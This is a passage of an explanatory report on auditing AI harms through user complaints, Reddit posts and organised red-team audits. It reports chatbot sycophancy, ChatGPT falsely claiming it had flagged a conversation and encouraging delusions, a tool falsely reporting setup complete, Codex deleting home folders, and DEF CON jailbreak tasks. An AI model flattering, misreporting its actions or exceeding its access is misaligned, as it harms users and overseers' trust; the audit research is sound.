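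Researchers protect participants by keeping the raw data private. Chen and colleagues published their code and enough data to reproduce their results, but not the browsing records. Chandio and Nithyanand do not plan to release any of their data. Withholding the data is the right choice for participants, but it makes the conclusions harder for others to check.

Recording members of some groups may be unacceptable at any sample size. *Empire Amplifier*, a 2026 audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used automated accounts partly to avoid surveilling children.

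### Combining reports with a random sample

An auditor can use recordings to estimate the reporting rate, which is the share of harmful sessions that users report. Reviewers label a random sample of sessions as harmful or harmless by a stated standard, without knowing which ones users reported. If they find 40 harmful sessions and users reported 4 of them, the estimated reporting rate is 4 / 40, or 10%.

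The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 23%, using the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples. It is wide because the estimate depends on so few reports. A single extra one would have raised it to 12.5%. Labelling more sessions helps only to the extent that it turns up more harmful ones, which is expensive when harm is rare:

| Harmful sessions found | Of these, reported | 95% interval for the reporting rate | Sessions to label if 0.5% are harmful |
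|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 4% to 23% | 8,000 |
| 400 | 40 | 7% to 13% | 80,000 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 9% to 11% | 800,000 |

These intervals assume that the sessions are independent, but several may come from the same person, who either always reports or never does. In their study of Prolific workers, Sehgal and colleagues found chatbot help in 7,100 of 712,930 tasks, or 1.00%. Treating every task as independent would give an interval of about 0.97% to 1.02%. But 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases, and allowing for this gives an interval of 0.72% to 1.32%, about 13 times as wide. An auditor could limit the problem by sampling only one session per user and giving more weight to the sessions of people who use the system more.

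An auditor who also knows the total number of sessions can estimate the reporting rate more precisely from the same 8,000 labels. Suppose there were a million sessions that month, and users sent 500 reports that the auditor has verified by the same standard the reviewers use. If 0.5% of all sessions were harmful, as in the sample, there were 5,000 harmful sessions and the reporting rate is 500 / 5,000, or 10% again. The interval narrows to about 7% to 14%, because the calculation uses all 500 reports instead of the four that happened to fall in the sample. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the number of harmful sessions, which could be from about 3,700 to 6,800.

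The auditor already knows from the random sample how common harm was that month. The reporting rate becomes useful later, when the auditor has new reports but no new sample. If verified reports rise from 500 to 1,000 and users still report 10% of harmful sessions, the number of harmful sessions has doubled to 10,000. The auditor would need to repeat the sampling periodically, because a new report button or a news story could change how readily people complain.

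Reports can also reveal faults that a random sample would probably miss. A fault that occurs in one session in 100,000 has only about an 8% chance of appearing among 8,000 random sessions. Over 100 million sessions it would occur about 1,000 times, and if users reported 10% of those occurrences, they would send about 100 reports.

But an overall reporting rate of 10% may not apply to any particular kind of harm. Suppose 10 of the 40 harmful sessions contained lurid threats, 30 contained subtly wrong medical advice, and all four reports were about threats. Users would then have reported 40% of the sessions with threats and none of those with bad advice. Dividing the number of reports about medical advice by 10% would give an estimate of zero harmful sessions, although the sample contained 30.

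Reviewers' mistakes matter too. If they wrongly flag one harmless session in 1,000, about 8 of the 40 sessions they call harmful will be harmless. With four genuine reports, the true figure would be 4 in 32, or 12.5%. Software can make labelling cheaper but adds its own errors. Sehgal and colleagues used a language model to label tasks and compared its labels with human judgments on 100 of them. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good, but an auditor looking for something that occurs in one session in 200 would want people to check every session the model flags and a sample of the rest.

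A company could run this design on its own logs. Outsiders could try a version with donated ChatGPT histories by treating a thumbs-down as a report, since the downloaded history lists the answers the user rated. A thumbs-down takes less effort than filling in a form, so the result would not apply directly to a separate reporting site. Mozilla could have measured its volunteers' reporting rate from a random sample of their viewing, instead of leaving others to estimate it from YouTube's figure for all users.

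## Unprompted user reports about chatbots

Most people who complain about a chatbot weren't asked to by a researcher. They post a screenshot on X, start a thread on Reddit or press the thumbs-down button. Nobody records how many good conversations they had before the bad one, so their complaints can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Users have still exposed several serious faults this way, including some that the companies' own tests had missed.

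### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version had generally done well in the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead with the release, but its launch checks had not included a test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with whatever they say.

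Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a harsher account from The New York Times. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but OpenAI overruled it because the A/B test showed that users kept coming back.

Some of the people who posted examples found the fault by accident, and others went looking for it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about feeling hungry and dizzy. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". Dai and colleagues compare posts like this to red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. A provoked answer can prove that a fault exists, but it can't show how often ordinary users encounter it.

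OpenAI watched the early reaction over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. Dai and colleagues put the time from the first complaints to the withdrawal at about a week, but by OpenAI's dates the whole episode lasted about five days.

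This case was unusually easy to confirm. The update had reached everyone who used ChatGPT's default model, so anyone who doubted a screenshot could ask ChatGPT a leading question and see how it answered. OpenAI also had its own usage data.

Users had also helped cause the fault they exposed. Companies train chatbots partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to produce more answers like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. It now believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

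The same preference may explain why the A/B test looked good. People can enjoy a flattering answer and object only after they notice the pattern or see it in someone else's screenshot. High ratings and a lack of complaints are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is harmless.

### Delusions that built up over weeks

A month before that update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders had received a flood of puzzling emails. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, says they came from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as nobody else had. The Decoder observes that this sounded like positive feedback but was a warning sign. A form for reporting problems would have missed these people, because they didn't know anything was wrong.

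Some complaints about chatbots come from users' families and partners. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that in March 2025 a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about OpenAI after her son had what she called a "delusional breakdown". Pinugu's *Is ChatGPT fueling delusions?* recounts a Reddit post by a 27-year-old teacher whose partner had started using ChatGPT to organise his schedule. After a month he started trusting it more than he trusted any person, and eventually he believed it let him talk directly to God. The thread went viral, and other people added stories about their own partners and relatives.

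A relative can see that someone has changed but often can't see the conversations that might explain why. The teacher's post could alert an auditor to a possible fault, but it couldn't show whether ChatGPT had introduced the belief, encouraged one already forming, or merely failed to challenge it.

Answering that question requires the full conversation, which became available in a few cases. One user, Brooks, had no history of mental illness and spent about three weeks in a delusion before escaping it with the help of a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, then studied the whole exchange and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). A user who believes that claim has good reason not to send their own report.

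Researchers have since collected more of these records. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on usable logs from 19 people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered advertisements or heard about the study from others, and some came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Journalists had already investigated several of the cases and corroborated the real-life events in the logs, which is much stronger verification than a screenshot gets. But everyone in the study had realised that something was wrong, so the study provides little evidence about people who are still deluded.

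The Times identified nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These are only the cases its journalists could find, at a time when hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week. The true number could be far larger, and some of these people might have become ill without a chatbot. The cases were reason enough to investigate the problem, but they can't be used to calculate how often it happens.

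OpenAI corrected the flattering update within days, but the Times was still trying to establish the extent of the delusions in November, eight months after the emails. Delusions still occurred after OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o. In May, after weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, an accountant in New York became convinced that he was living in a simulation. He asked whether he could fly off a 19-storey building if he truly believed he could, and ChatGPT assured him that he would not fall.

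Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, which found that posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o first came out in May 2024. Anyone tracking those posts could have noticed the increase almost as it happened, and might have recognised a developing risk earlier. The increase would not have revealed the delusions, but it would have been a good reason to test how the model behaved in long, emotional conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test for chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, similarly calls for data from long conversations with vulnerable people, which general collections of chat logs don't adequately cover.

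### Complaints that a model has got worse

Many complaints are vaguer than these. Users say that a model has become lazy, forgetful or stupid, meaning that bad answers have become more common. One bad answer cannot prove this, because every model sometimes gives bad answers.

Complaints of this kind about Anthropic's Claude models multiplied in late August 2025. One Reddit user, quoted by The Decoder (2025), called Claude "significantly dumber". Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, noted that such complaints often prove unfounded, but that Anthropic had confirmed a fault lasting 56.5 hours.

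InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the three bugs Anthropic eventually found. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted the output, and the third came from the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips. The bugs overlapped and affected different models in different ways, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

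The first bug had started on 5 August. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), it affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. But complaints did not surge until late August, when the first bug was getting worse and the others had begun. When the bug affected only 0.8% of requests, users evidently did not notice it, or did not complain enough for anyone to recognise it.

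Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also slowed the investigation because, as it explains in a passage quoted by Willison, they limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly ones that users have not submitted as feedback. A report sent through the product therefore gave engineers access to evidence that a complaint on Reddit did not. In its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

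Much the same thing happened in spring 2026. People complained for weeks that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three separate changes:

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but less intelligent answers |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
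| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it initially couldn't reproduce the problems through its tests or its staff's own use. Two unrelated experiments partly hid the second fault from its engineers. The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop appeared only in one of a broader set of tests run after the complaints. Anthropic credited the users who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

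Fortune (2026) reports that by then some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, but that is hard to reconcile with the first change on the list. It deliberately reduced how long Claude reasoned by default, after its own tests showed a slight loss of intelligence, though it says it did so to cut delays and help users stay within their usage limits. Users had correctly suspected that Claude was reasoning less, though some may have been mistaken about the motive.

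### Complaints that nobody could confirm

Listing only the complaints that proved correct would make users look more reliable than they are. In August 2024, many people agreed with a Reddit post that began "Claude absolutely got dumbed down recently". The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* reports that Anthropic investigated, found no widespread problem, and said it had not changed the model or the system that runs it.

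People who are happy with Claude have little reason to read or reply to a thread about its decline. Some commenters may also have started noticing ordinary mistakes only after reading that the model had got worse. Agreement in such a thread is therefore weak evidence of a decline, though one user demanded an investigation because "too many people are agreeing with me in the comments".

Chance alone can produce many sincere complaints. Suppose a million people each give a chatbot 20 tasks a week, and its failure rate stays at 10%. The average person will see two failures a week, but in any given week about 2,400 people will see seven or more by chance. To many of them, the model will seem to have suddenly gotten worse, and that is easily enough people to fill a Reddit thread. The Decoder adds that users may develop unrealistic expectations as they get used to a model.

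The 2024 complaints remain unconfirmed, but none of this proves they were mistaken. Only Anthropic could check them, and a year later its tests missed three bugs.

OpenAI investigated a similar wave of complaints about Codex, its programming assistant, in autumn 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) describes how engineers improved the feedback command to trace reported conversations to the exact hardware involved, and sorted through more than 100 reports a day. They found no "conclusive large issue" that would explain a steady decline.

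The team did find several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex also became less accurate when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more. In less than 0.25% of sessions, a bug could make it switch languages mid-sentence. But the team found no general slowdown to match the complaints about speed, and said response times had improved.

Changes in how people used Codex could explain some of the rest. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a user says they wrote over 300,000 lines of solid code with it in August but could not isolate one persistent bug more than a month later. Codex may have deteriorated, but a bug is also harder to find in a program that has grown that large.

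The investigation missed a real cause of at least some of the complaints about speed. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traces a slowdown to a security change released on 1 October 2025. The change stopped programs run by Codex from finding certain software libraries on some users' computers, so those programs silently used slower methods. One of Fitch's test programs took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI fixed the problem in January 2026, a day after receiving Fitch's analysis, and thanked Fitch in its release notes. Because the fault affected only certain setups, it would barely have changed an average across all users.

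People can also support a complaint with bad evidence. In April 2026 a company called BridgeMind claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", or secretly weakened. Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 'Nerfed' Criticized* reports that the model's accuracy on BridgeMind's test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. But the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30, and according to Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'*, the change on the tasks common to both was within normal variation. Claude Code did have faults that spring, so an auditor who dismissed every complaint because of the bad test would also have been wrong.

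### Searching millions of Reddit posts

All these cases became known because enough people complained about the same thing at once. Software could find less obvious problems by processing far more posts than a person can read. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, gathered 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, covering January 2025 to June 2026. A language model flagged 575,000 of them as being about harm from AI, then sorted these into 12 categories and 47 narrower ones, at a total cost of about $3,500.

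The definition of harm was broad, covering bad outputs, anxiety about AI, and harm to people who had never used the system. The most common category was user frustration, which applied to 45% of the flagged posts, and Rowe and colleagues say many of these were routine complaints about usability. They describe posts as "partial, distributed and noisy traces" of harm and do not treat them as ground truth.

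To check the model's choices, two researchers reviewed 50 posts it had flagged and 50 it had not. They reported a precision of 0.70 (70% of the flagged posts were about AI harm) and a recall of 0.97 (the model had flagged 97% of the sampled posts that were about AI harm). Those figures imply that the model was right about 35 of the 50 flagged posts and missed one among the other 50.

Applying these results to the whole collection gives a rough estimate of its contents:

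| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the collection | 575,000 | about 5.1 million |
| Posts checked | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, about AI harm | 35 (70%) | 1 (2%) |
| Estimated harm posts in the collection | about 400,000 | about 100,000 |
| 95% interval | 320,000 to 470,000 | 18,000 to 540,000 |

So about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts probably don't belong there, though because the sample was only 50 posts, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 110,000 to 250,000.

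The number of missed posts is even less certain, because posts the model flagged made up half of the sample but only a tenth of the collection. Each unflagged post that the researchers checked therefore represents more than 100,000 others, compared with 11,500 for each flagged post. Finding one more missed post would have doubled the estimate of missed posts to about 200,000.

The recall of 0.97 therefore describes the sample, not the whole collection. If the model correctly flagged 400,000 posts and missed 100,000, it found only about 80% of the posts it should have flagged. Checking more unflagged posts would make the estimate much more precise. If the researchers had found 20 missed posts among 1,000 unflagged ones, the estimate would still be about 100,000, but the interval would shrink to between 66,000 and 157,000.

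Even a perfect count of posts would not show how many harmful outputs chatbots produce, because one notorious answer can prompt thousands of posts while most bad answers prompt none. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general population, as Rowe and colleagues acknowledge.

The number of harm posts rose over the 18 months, but the way the researchers chose the 1,000 forums may have made the rise look steeper than it was. They selected the forums with the highest proportions of such posts in May and June 2026, the last two months, so forums where people had complained a lot in 2025 and then stopped were less likely to be included.

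Sudden jumps are more convincing, especially when they coincide with a known event. Posts from people grieving for a discontinued chatbot spiked in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. Rowe and colleagues found about 8,500 posts on this theme, which had no direct equivalent in the expert lists of AI harms they reviewed. Discovering kinds of harm not already listed is probably the best use of the method for an auditor.

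Rowe and colleagues suggest that the same software could sort app-store reviews and customer support tickets, though they tested it only on Reddit. App reviews would have the advantage of being tied to a particular product.

### What people post and what they keep to themselves

Dai and colleagues point out that sycophancy was well suited to social media because it affected nearly everyone and screenshots of it could be funny or shocking. In the formula for expected reports, p was high. People may report even a rare fault if it is obvious. Codex's language bug affected fewer than one session in 400, but a sentence that began in English and ended in Korean was hard to miss.

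A few reports can also be enough when the damage is serious. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated what it called "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company said this happened most often when people gave Codex full access to their computer without the usual protections. While trying to set up a temporary folder, the model would delete the user's home folder by mistake. The users knew exactly what they had lost, which gave OpenAI something specific to look for.

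Other faults give the user no sign that anything is wrong. One person in the Reddit collection said that an AI tool had repeatedly told them their system was "fully set up", and that they found out only by testing it that the tool had never built a crucial part. Someone who trusted the tool and skipped the test would have had nothing to report, at least until something broke.

Embarrassment keeps other people from sharing their chats. Another Reddit user told a chatbot about their intrusive thoughts, as if it were a therapist. They later deleted the conversations and their account, but were still terrified that the chats would leak. They were willing to describe that fear anonymously, but someone in their position is unlikely to publish a transcript, however badly the chatbot behaved. An auditor may then hear about a harm without getting the evidence needed to verify it.

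A complaint to an authority doesn't depend on public attention. The mother who complained to the Federal Trade Commission wrote in March 2025, before the viral Reddit thread made such delusions widely known. But she could complain only because she had noticed a change in her son. To find faults that neither users nor the people close to them would notice, auditors need people who look for them, which organised user audits try to provide.

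## Organised audits in which users test AI systems

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Twitter's photo-cropping software had favoured him over a Black colleague. That weekend, other users tried the software on pictures of people of different races, genders and ages. Ten months later, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021), Twitter invited the public to look for bias in the same software and offered prizes for the best evidence.

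Tech Brew's *Twitter just led first-ever bug bounty AI bias* (2021) reports that four judges scored the entries by the type of harm, how much damage it did and how many people it affected. The winner received $3,500 for showing that the software preferred slim, young faces with light or warm skin. Other winning entries, listed in Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, showed that the software disfavoured people with white or grey hair and preferred English writing to Arabic. Someone posting a single photo would probably not have noticed either fault. Organised audits can find faults like these because they recruit people to look, give them a task and a form, and check what they submit.

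### Testing a reported pattern on new data

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) proposed a way for developers to tell whether an AI error, such as a badly cropped photo, is a fluke or part of a pattern. They collected "failure reports", in which people describe in their own words how or why a system failed on a particular input. In ordinary software, one bug report can be enough to locate the faulty code. AI systems make many one-off mistakes and leave no comparable trace of the cause, so developers need several reports of the same problem and then have to test whether the pattern is real.

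Cabrera and colleagues studied ten AI practitioners working with a model that detects whether the person in a photo is wearing glasses. The model was right more than 99% of the time. Using software that groups similar reports, the practitioners formed theories about what the model got wrong, then tested them by finding similar photos or altering existing ones.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 reports mention thin frames. If a fifth of the people with glasses wear thin frames, we would expect about that many reports even if the frames made no difference. The developer therefore collects 1,000 new photos of people in thin frames and 1,000 of people in thick ones. If the model gets 60 of the first group wrong and 10 of the second, thin frames are a problem. Users' willingness to complain can't affect that result, because the developer chose the photos without regard to who had reported what.

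Cabrera and colleagues also found that the model performed better after it was retrained with extra data on the faults the practitioners had identified. The method works only where users understand the input and can see the output, so it would be of little use for a credit score based on records the applicant never sees.

### What 45 students reported with WeAudit

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website for this kind of testing. They had 45 students at an American university use it on Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. After a short introduction, the students spent 40 minutes looking for harmful images. They could then discuss their findings in an online forum for three weeks.

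The website let them compare the results of two prompts side by side. One student saw nothing wrong with the images of "Pakistani people" until they compared them with images of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Of the 164 reports, 74% included comparisons between prompts.

In each report, the students described what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if the problem were fixed. They also added 372 tags in total. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups, and "stereotyping social groups" made up 56% of the tags for types of harm.

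These percentages partly reflect what the students had been shown. The website offered examples of harmful images from earlier audits, and students who viewed more examples sent more reports per prompt they tried. Some of those reports closely copied the examples. After seeing an example about "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles, one student reported a difference between "professional" and "unprofessional" headshots.

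Deng and colleagues then recruited 84 people through Prolific to review the reports. On average, 80% agreed that they could "understand why the reporter finds this AI behavior harmful". This figure measures whether a report is intelligible, not whether the fault is real or how common it is. For example, a reviewer can understand the complaint about the Pakistani images without knowing whether the next batch would show the same gap.

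A report can make sense and still describe a result that arose by chance. If a student compares 20 pairs of prompts, and each pair has a 5% chance of producing a striking difference by luck, the student has a 64% chance of finding at least one such difference.

Ten people who evaluate generative AI for companies reviewed the results and found the reports useful, especially the explanations of who was harmed. One said they had "learned so much just from skimming" the reports. The same person had earlier told the researchers that their own team had no ground truth against which to check testers' findings. However, the reviewers and the researchers found dozens of the reports hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues suspect this was partly because the form did not ask what the images would be used for.

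When reviewers could not understand a complaint, it was usually because the writing was unclear. But in a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm and most of the reviewers did not. Deng and colleagues suggest that these reports may have come from students whose social group included few of the reviewers. An auditor who discarded every report that most reviewers rejected would lose these reports.

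### What judges accept and reject

Judges at other events had to decide whether a tester had found a fault. DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, hosted a public test of chatbots in 2023, and the test's organisers published figures in *Generative Red Team Challenge*. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes another test at DEF CON in 2024. Guo, Venkit and colleagues (2024) ran a contest at Pennsylvania State University to find bias in AI tools, which they report in *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?*. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups tried to make a language model behave harmfully.

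| Event | Submissions or attempts | Accepted | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 6,384 | 2,702 (42%) | The tester completed a set task |
| DEF CON 2024 | 200 | Judges sent most back at first review | Evidence of a systematic flaw |
| Penn State contest | 66 retested | 53 (80%) | The bias appeared on at least one of nine models |
| Test by stereotyped groups | 82 | 52 (63%) | The attack succeeded |

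The rates mostly reflect how demanding each test was. At DEF CON 2023, 2,244 people attempted 21 tasks, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number or invent a US law. For many misinformation tasks, judges had to confirm the error on Wikipedia, which gave them a clear standard but ruled out mistakes on subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. The organisers put the acceptance rate at 45.39%, but 2,702 accepted out of 6,384 submissions is 42.3%. The higher figure would fit a total of about 5,950, so they may have left some submissions out.

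The 2024 event set a harder task. Its 495 participants had to show that OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not match its published documentation. The most common reason judges rejected a report was that it gave only one example of a known type of failure.

The organisers responded by offering $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Testers began mass-producing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, often by disguising the user's intent. The organisers stopped paying for single jailbreaks by the end of the first day. One security engineer was frustrated by these rules but talked to the judges, learned to demonstrate systematic flaws, and earned $2,350. The organisers had given participants little direction at the start, which probably caused some of the early rejections.

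Accepting a report did not always mean that the model needed fixing. Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. Its documentation had implied that this was an appropriate use, so the organisers changed the documentation.

They could also check whether testers reported selectively, because the software recorded every prompt and answer. Without such a record, someone could submit three failures and leave out 97 good answers to similar questions. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), the proposal the event tested, would let a company reject a report if a fairer sample would not show the flaw. The tester could appeal to a panel, which could ask the company for data to support its decision.

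A full record also includes people who find nothing they want to submit. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a public contest to find harmful output from image generators, 214 people tried at least one prompt, but 88 submitted one.

The Penn State contest had the highest success rate, but its test was lenient. Its 52 entrants sent 75 valid submissions, each with a screenshot and an explanation. Guo and colleagues excluded nine, mainly for low quality, and ran each remaining prompt 20 times on each of nine models. A prompt that asked the model to write something passed if even one of those 180 attempts produced a biased answer. A prompt that produced a biased answer only 1% of the time would have had an 84% chance of passing.

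A prompt that asked for a choice between two options passed the retest if at least one of the nine models picked the same option at least 15 times out of 20. If all nine chose at random, about 32% of such prompts would pass. Most of the models in the screenshots were also not included in the retest, so it could show that a bias was widespread but not that a particular screenshot was genuine.

Reviewing submissions takes a lot of work, and AI has added to it. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of programmes that pay people to find security flaws, describes a growing number of spam and AI-generated reports that make genuine flaws harder to find.

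### Why testers' success rates don't show how often users meet a fault

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, 71 students tried to make a shopping chatbot fail, once on their own and once with an AI assistant that suggested attacks. Their average success rate was 4.0% alone and 14.2% with the assistant. The chatbot was the same both times, so the rate depended heavily on how the students tested it. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary shoppers get bad answers.

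Testers can make a rare problem look common. Suppose a chatbot always gives dangerous advice when someone asks for it in the form of a story. If testers try this in half their conversations and ordinary users do it in one of every 10,000, the fault will appear 5,000 times as often in the tests as in ordinary use. Testers can also miss a common harm, because a student with 12 minutes to test a chatbot won't find one that takes weeks to develop.

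Some faults that testers provoke also matter to ordinary users. Successful methods at DEF CON 2023 included role play and speaking with authority about a subject, according to the results reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The organisers warn that ordinary users can accidentally steer a model towards the answer they want to hear by telling it about their opinions and their lives. Only a random sample of ordinary conversations could show how often this happens.

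AI help can also make testers' judgments less independent. The students' assistant included a "Detector" that flagged possible failures in 275 of the 310 exchanges, and the students chose the same category of failure as the Detector in 96% of those. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Yet the researchers counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful, and some students complained that the Detector flagged harmless answers.

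A student's agreement with the Detector is therefore weak evidence that the Detector was right. An auditor could get more independent judgments by asking testers to record their own before they see the AI's.

### When lay people and experts disagree about harm

One entrant in the Penn State contest asked a chatbot whether to hire an undergraduate or a language model to analyse data. The chatbot chose the language model, and the entrant called this bias because it was an "unjustified preference". Experts on AI bias usually use the word to mean unequal treatment of social groups. The entrant reported the chatbot's behaviour correctly but used a broader definition of bias.

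Lay people may also have better reasons for their standard than experts have for theirs. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held workshops on AI auditing with 22 public school educators in Hawaiʻi. They give the example of a ChatGPT answer in which the islanders welcomed Captain Cook at first, tensions grew, and his visit ended "tragically" with his death. The answer omitted his attempt to kidnap the ruling chief of the island of Hawaiʻi and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians.

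A fact-checker might find nothing false in that answer, but a teacher could reasonably consider it unfit for a lesson. Hawaiʻi requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian culture, so an auditor could adopt the teacher's standard without relying on one person's taste.

In other cases the lay judgment is wrong. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 make everyday choices as characters from different social groups. They found 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly. They had searched for such differences, often by rewriting a situation that showed none, and they state that the total does not measure how common bias is.

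They then asked 500 Americans to compare pairs of these cases and choose which more urgently needed review. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women seem fearful, while another said it "definitely fits". Participants tended to dismiss differences they found believable, so a familiar stereotype could go uncriticised.

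Another participant thought the results must be wrong when male characters called caregivers more often than female characters did, because women are "more attentive to children's needs". The instructions explained that the cases were simulations, but this participant mistook the AI's choices for evidence about real men and women. An auditor should treat this as a misunderstanding of the study rather than a different standard of harm.

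Individual choices were also very inconsistent. Different people shown the same pair chose the same case 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Their combined choices were more informative, giving 70 cases clearly higher or lower priority than the rest, compared with about 17 expected by chance.

An auditor can find out whether a reporter made an error or applied a different standard from the expert by asking each of them separately what the system did, what facts the complaint depends on, and why the result is harmful. Logs or reference works can settle the factual questions. A user who complains that a chatbot invented a law, then withdraws the complaint on learning that the law exists, made an error. If the reporter and the expert agree on the facts but still disagree about the harm, they have different standards, and the auditor should publish the results under each.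 The auditor can also ask WeAudit's question, what the output would look like if the problem were fixed, because the answer often reveals what the reporter objected to. Without such answers, nobody can tell how many of the videos that Mozilla's research assistants passed were reported in error and how many under a different standard.

It also helps to compare reviewers who share the reporter's background with those who don't. Suppose eight of ten Pakistani reviewers consider a set of images demeaning, but only two of ten other reviewers do. The 50% average hides this difference, which is the most useful result because the Pakistani reviewers may know something the others don't. They could also share a false belief, but their agreement is a good reason to ask them what they saw.

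Some testers have both local knowledge and professional expertise. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, by Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, describes recruiting specialists in culture, languages and AI from nine Asian countries in November 2024. They tested four language models for stereotypes about social groups in their own countries and produced more than 1,000 successful prompts.

### Harms that appear on only one person's account

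WeAudit's reviewers could look at the same images as the student who reported them. Seeing the same output is much less informative when a system adapts to its user, because the harm may come from how it treats that person over time. Cha cites research in which GPT was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to people whose names are associated with Black Americans, and *Little Women* to people with women's names. Either film could be a good suggestion, so the stereotype becomes visible only when someone compares recommendations across many users, or when one user notices that the suggestions repeatedly relate to their race or sex.

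Users' judgments can also change. In another of Cha's examples, someone enjoys suggestions for food from their culture but later finds them reductive. Both judgments are sincere, so an auditor who collects them should record when the person made each one instead of treating one as a mistake.

An organised audit could recruit people to test their own accounts, where the system has already adapted to them. Cha warns that asking users to explain the harms that result requires them to give up time and privacy, and that this burden falls most heavily on minorities. Auditors can pay people for their time, but a participant may still have to reveal months of private conversation to show why an apparently harmless answer hurt them.

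## What older public reporting systems show about who reports

Drug regulators have relied for decades on reports that a medicine may have harmed someone. Doctors, other health professionals and drug companies send most of these reports, but patients can send them too. Researchers have measured the reporting rate for side effects dozens of times, and their results can be used as real values for p in the formula for expected reports.

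### How many side effects go unreported

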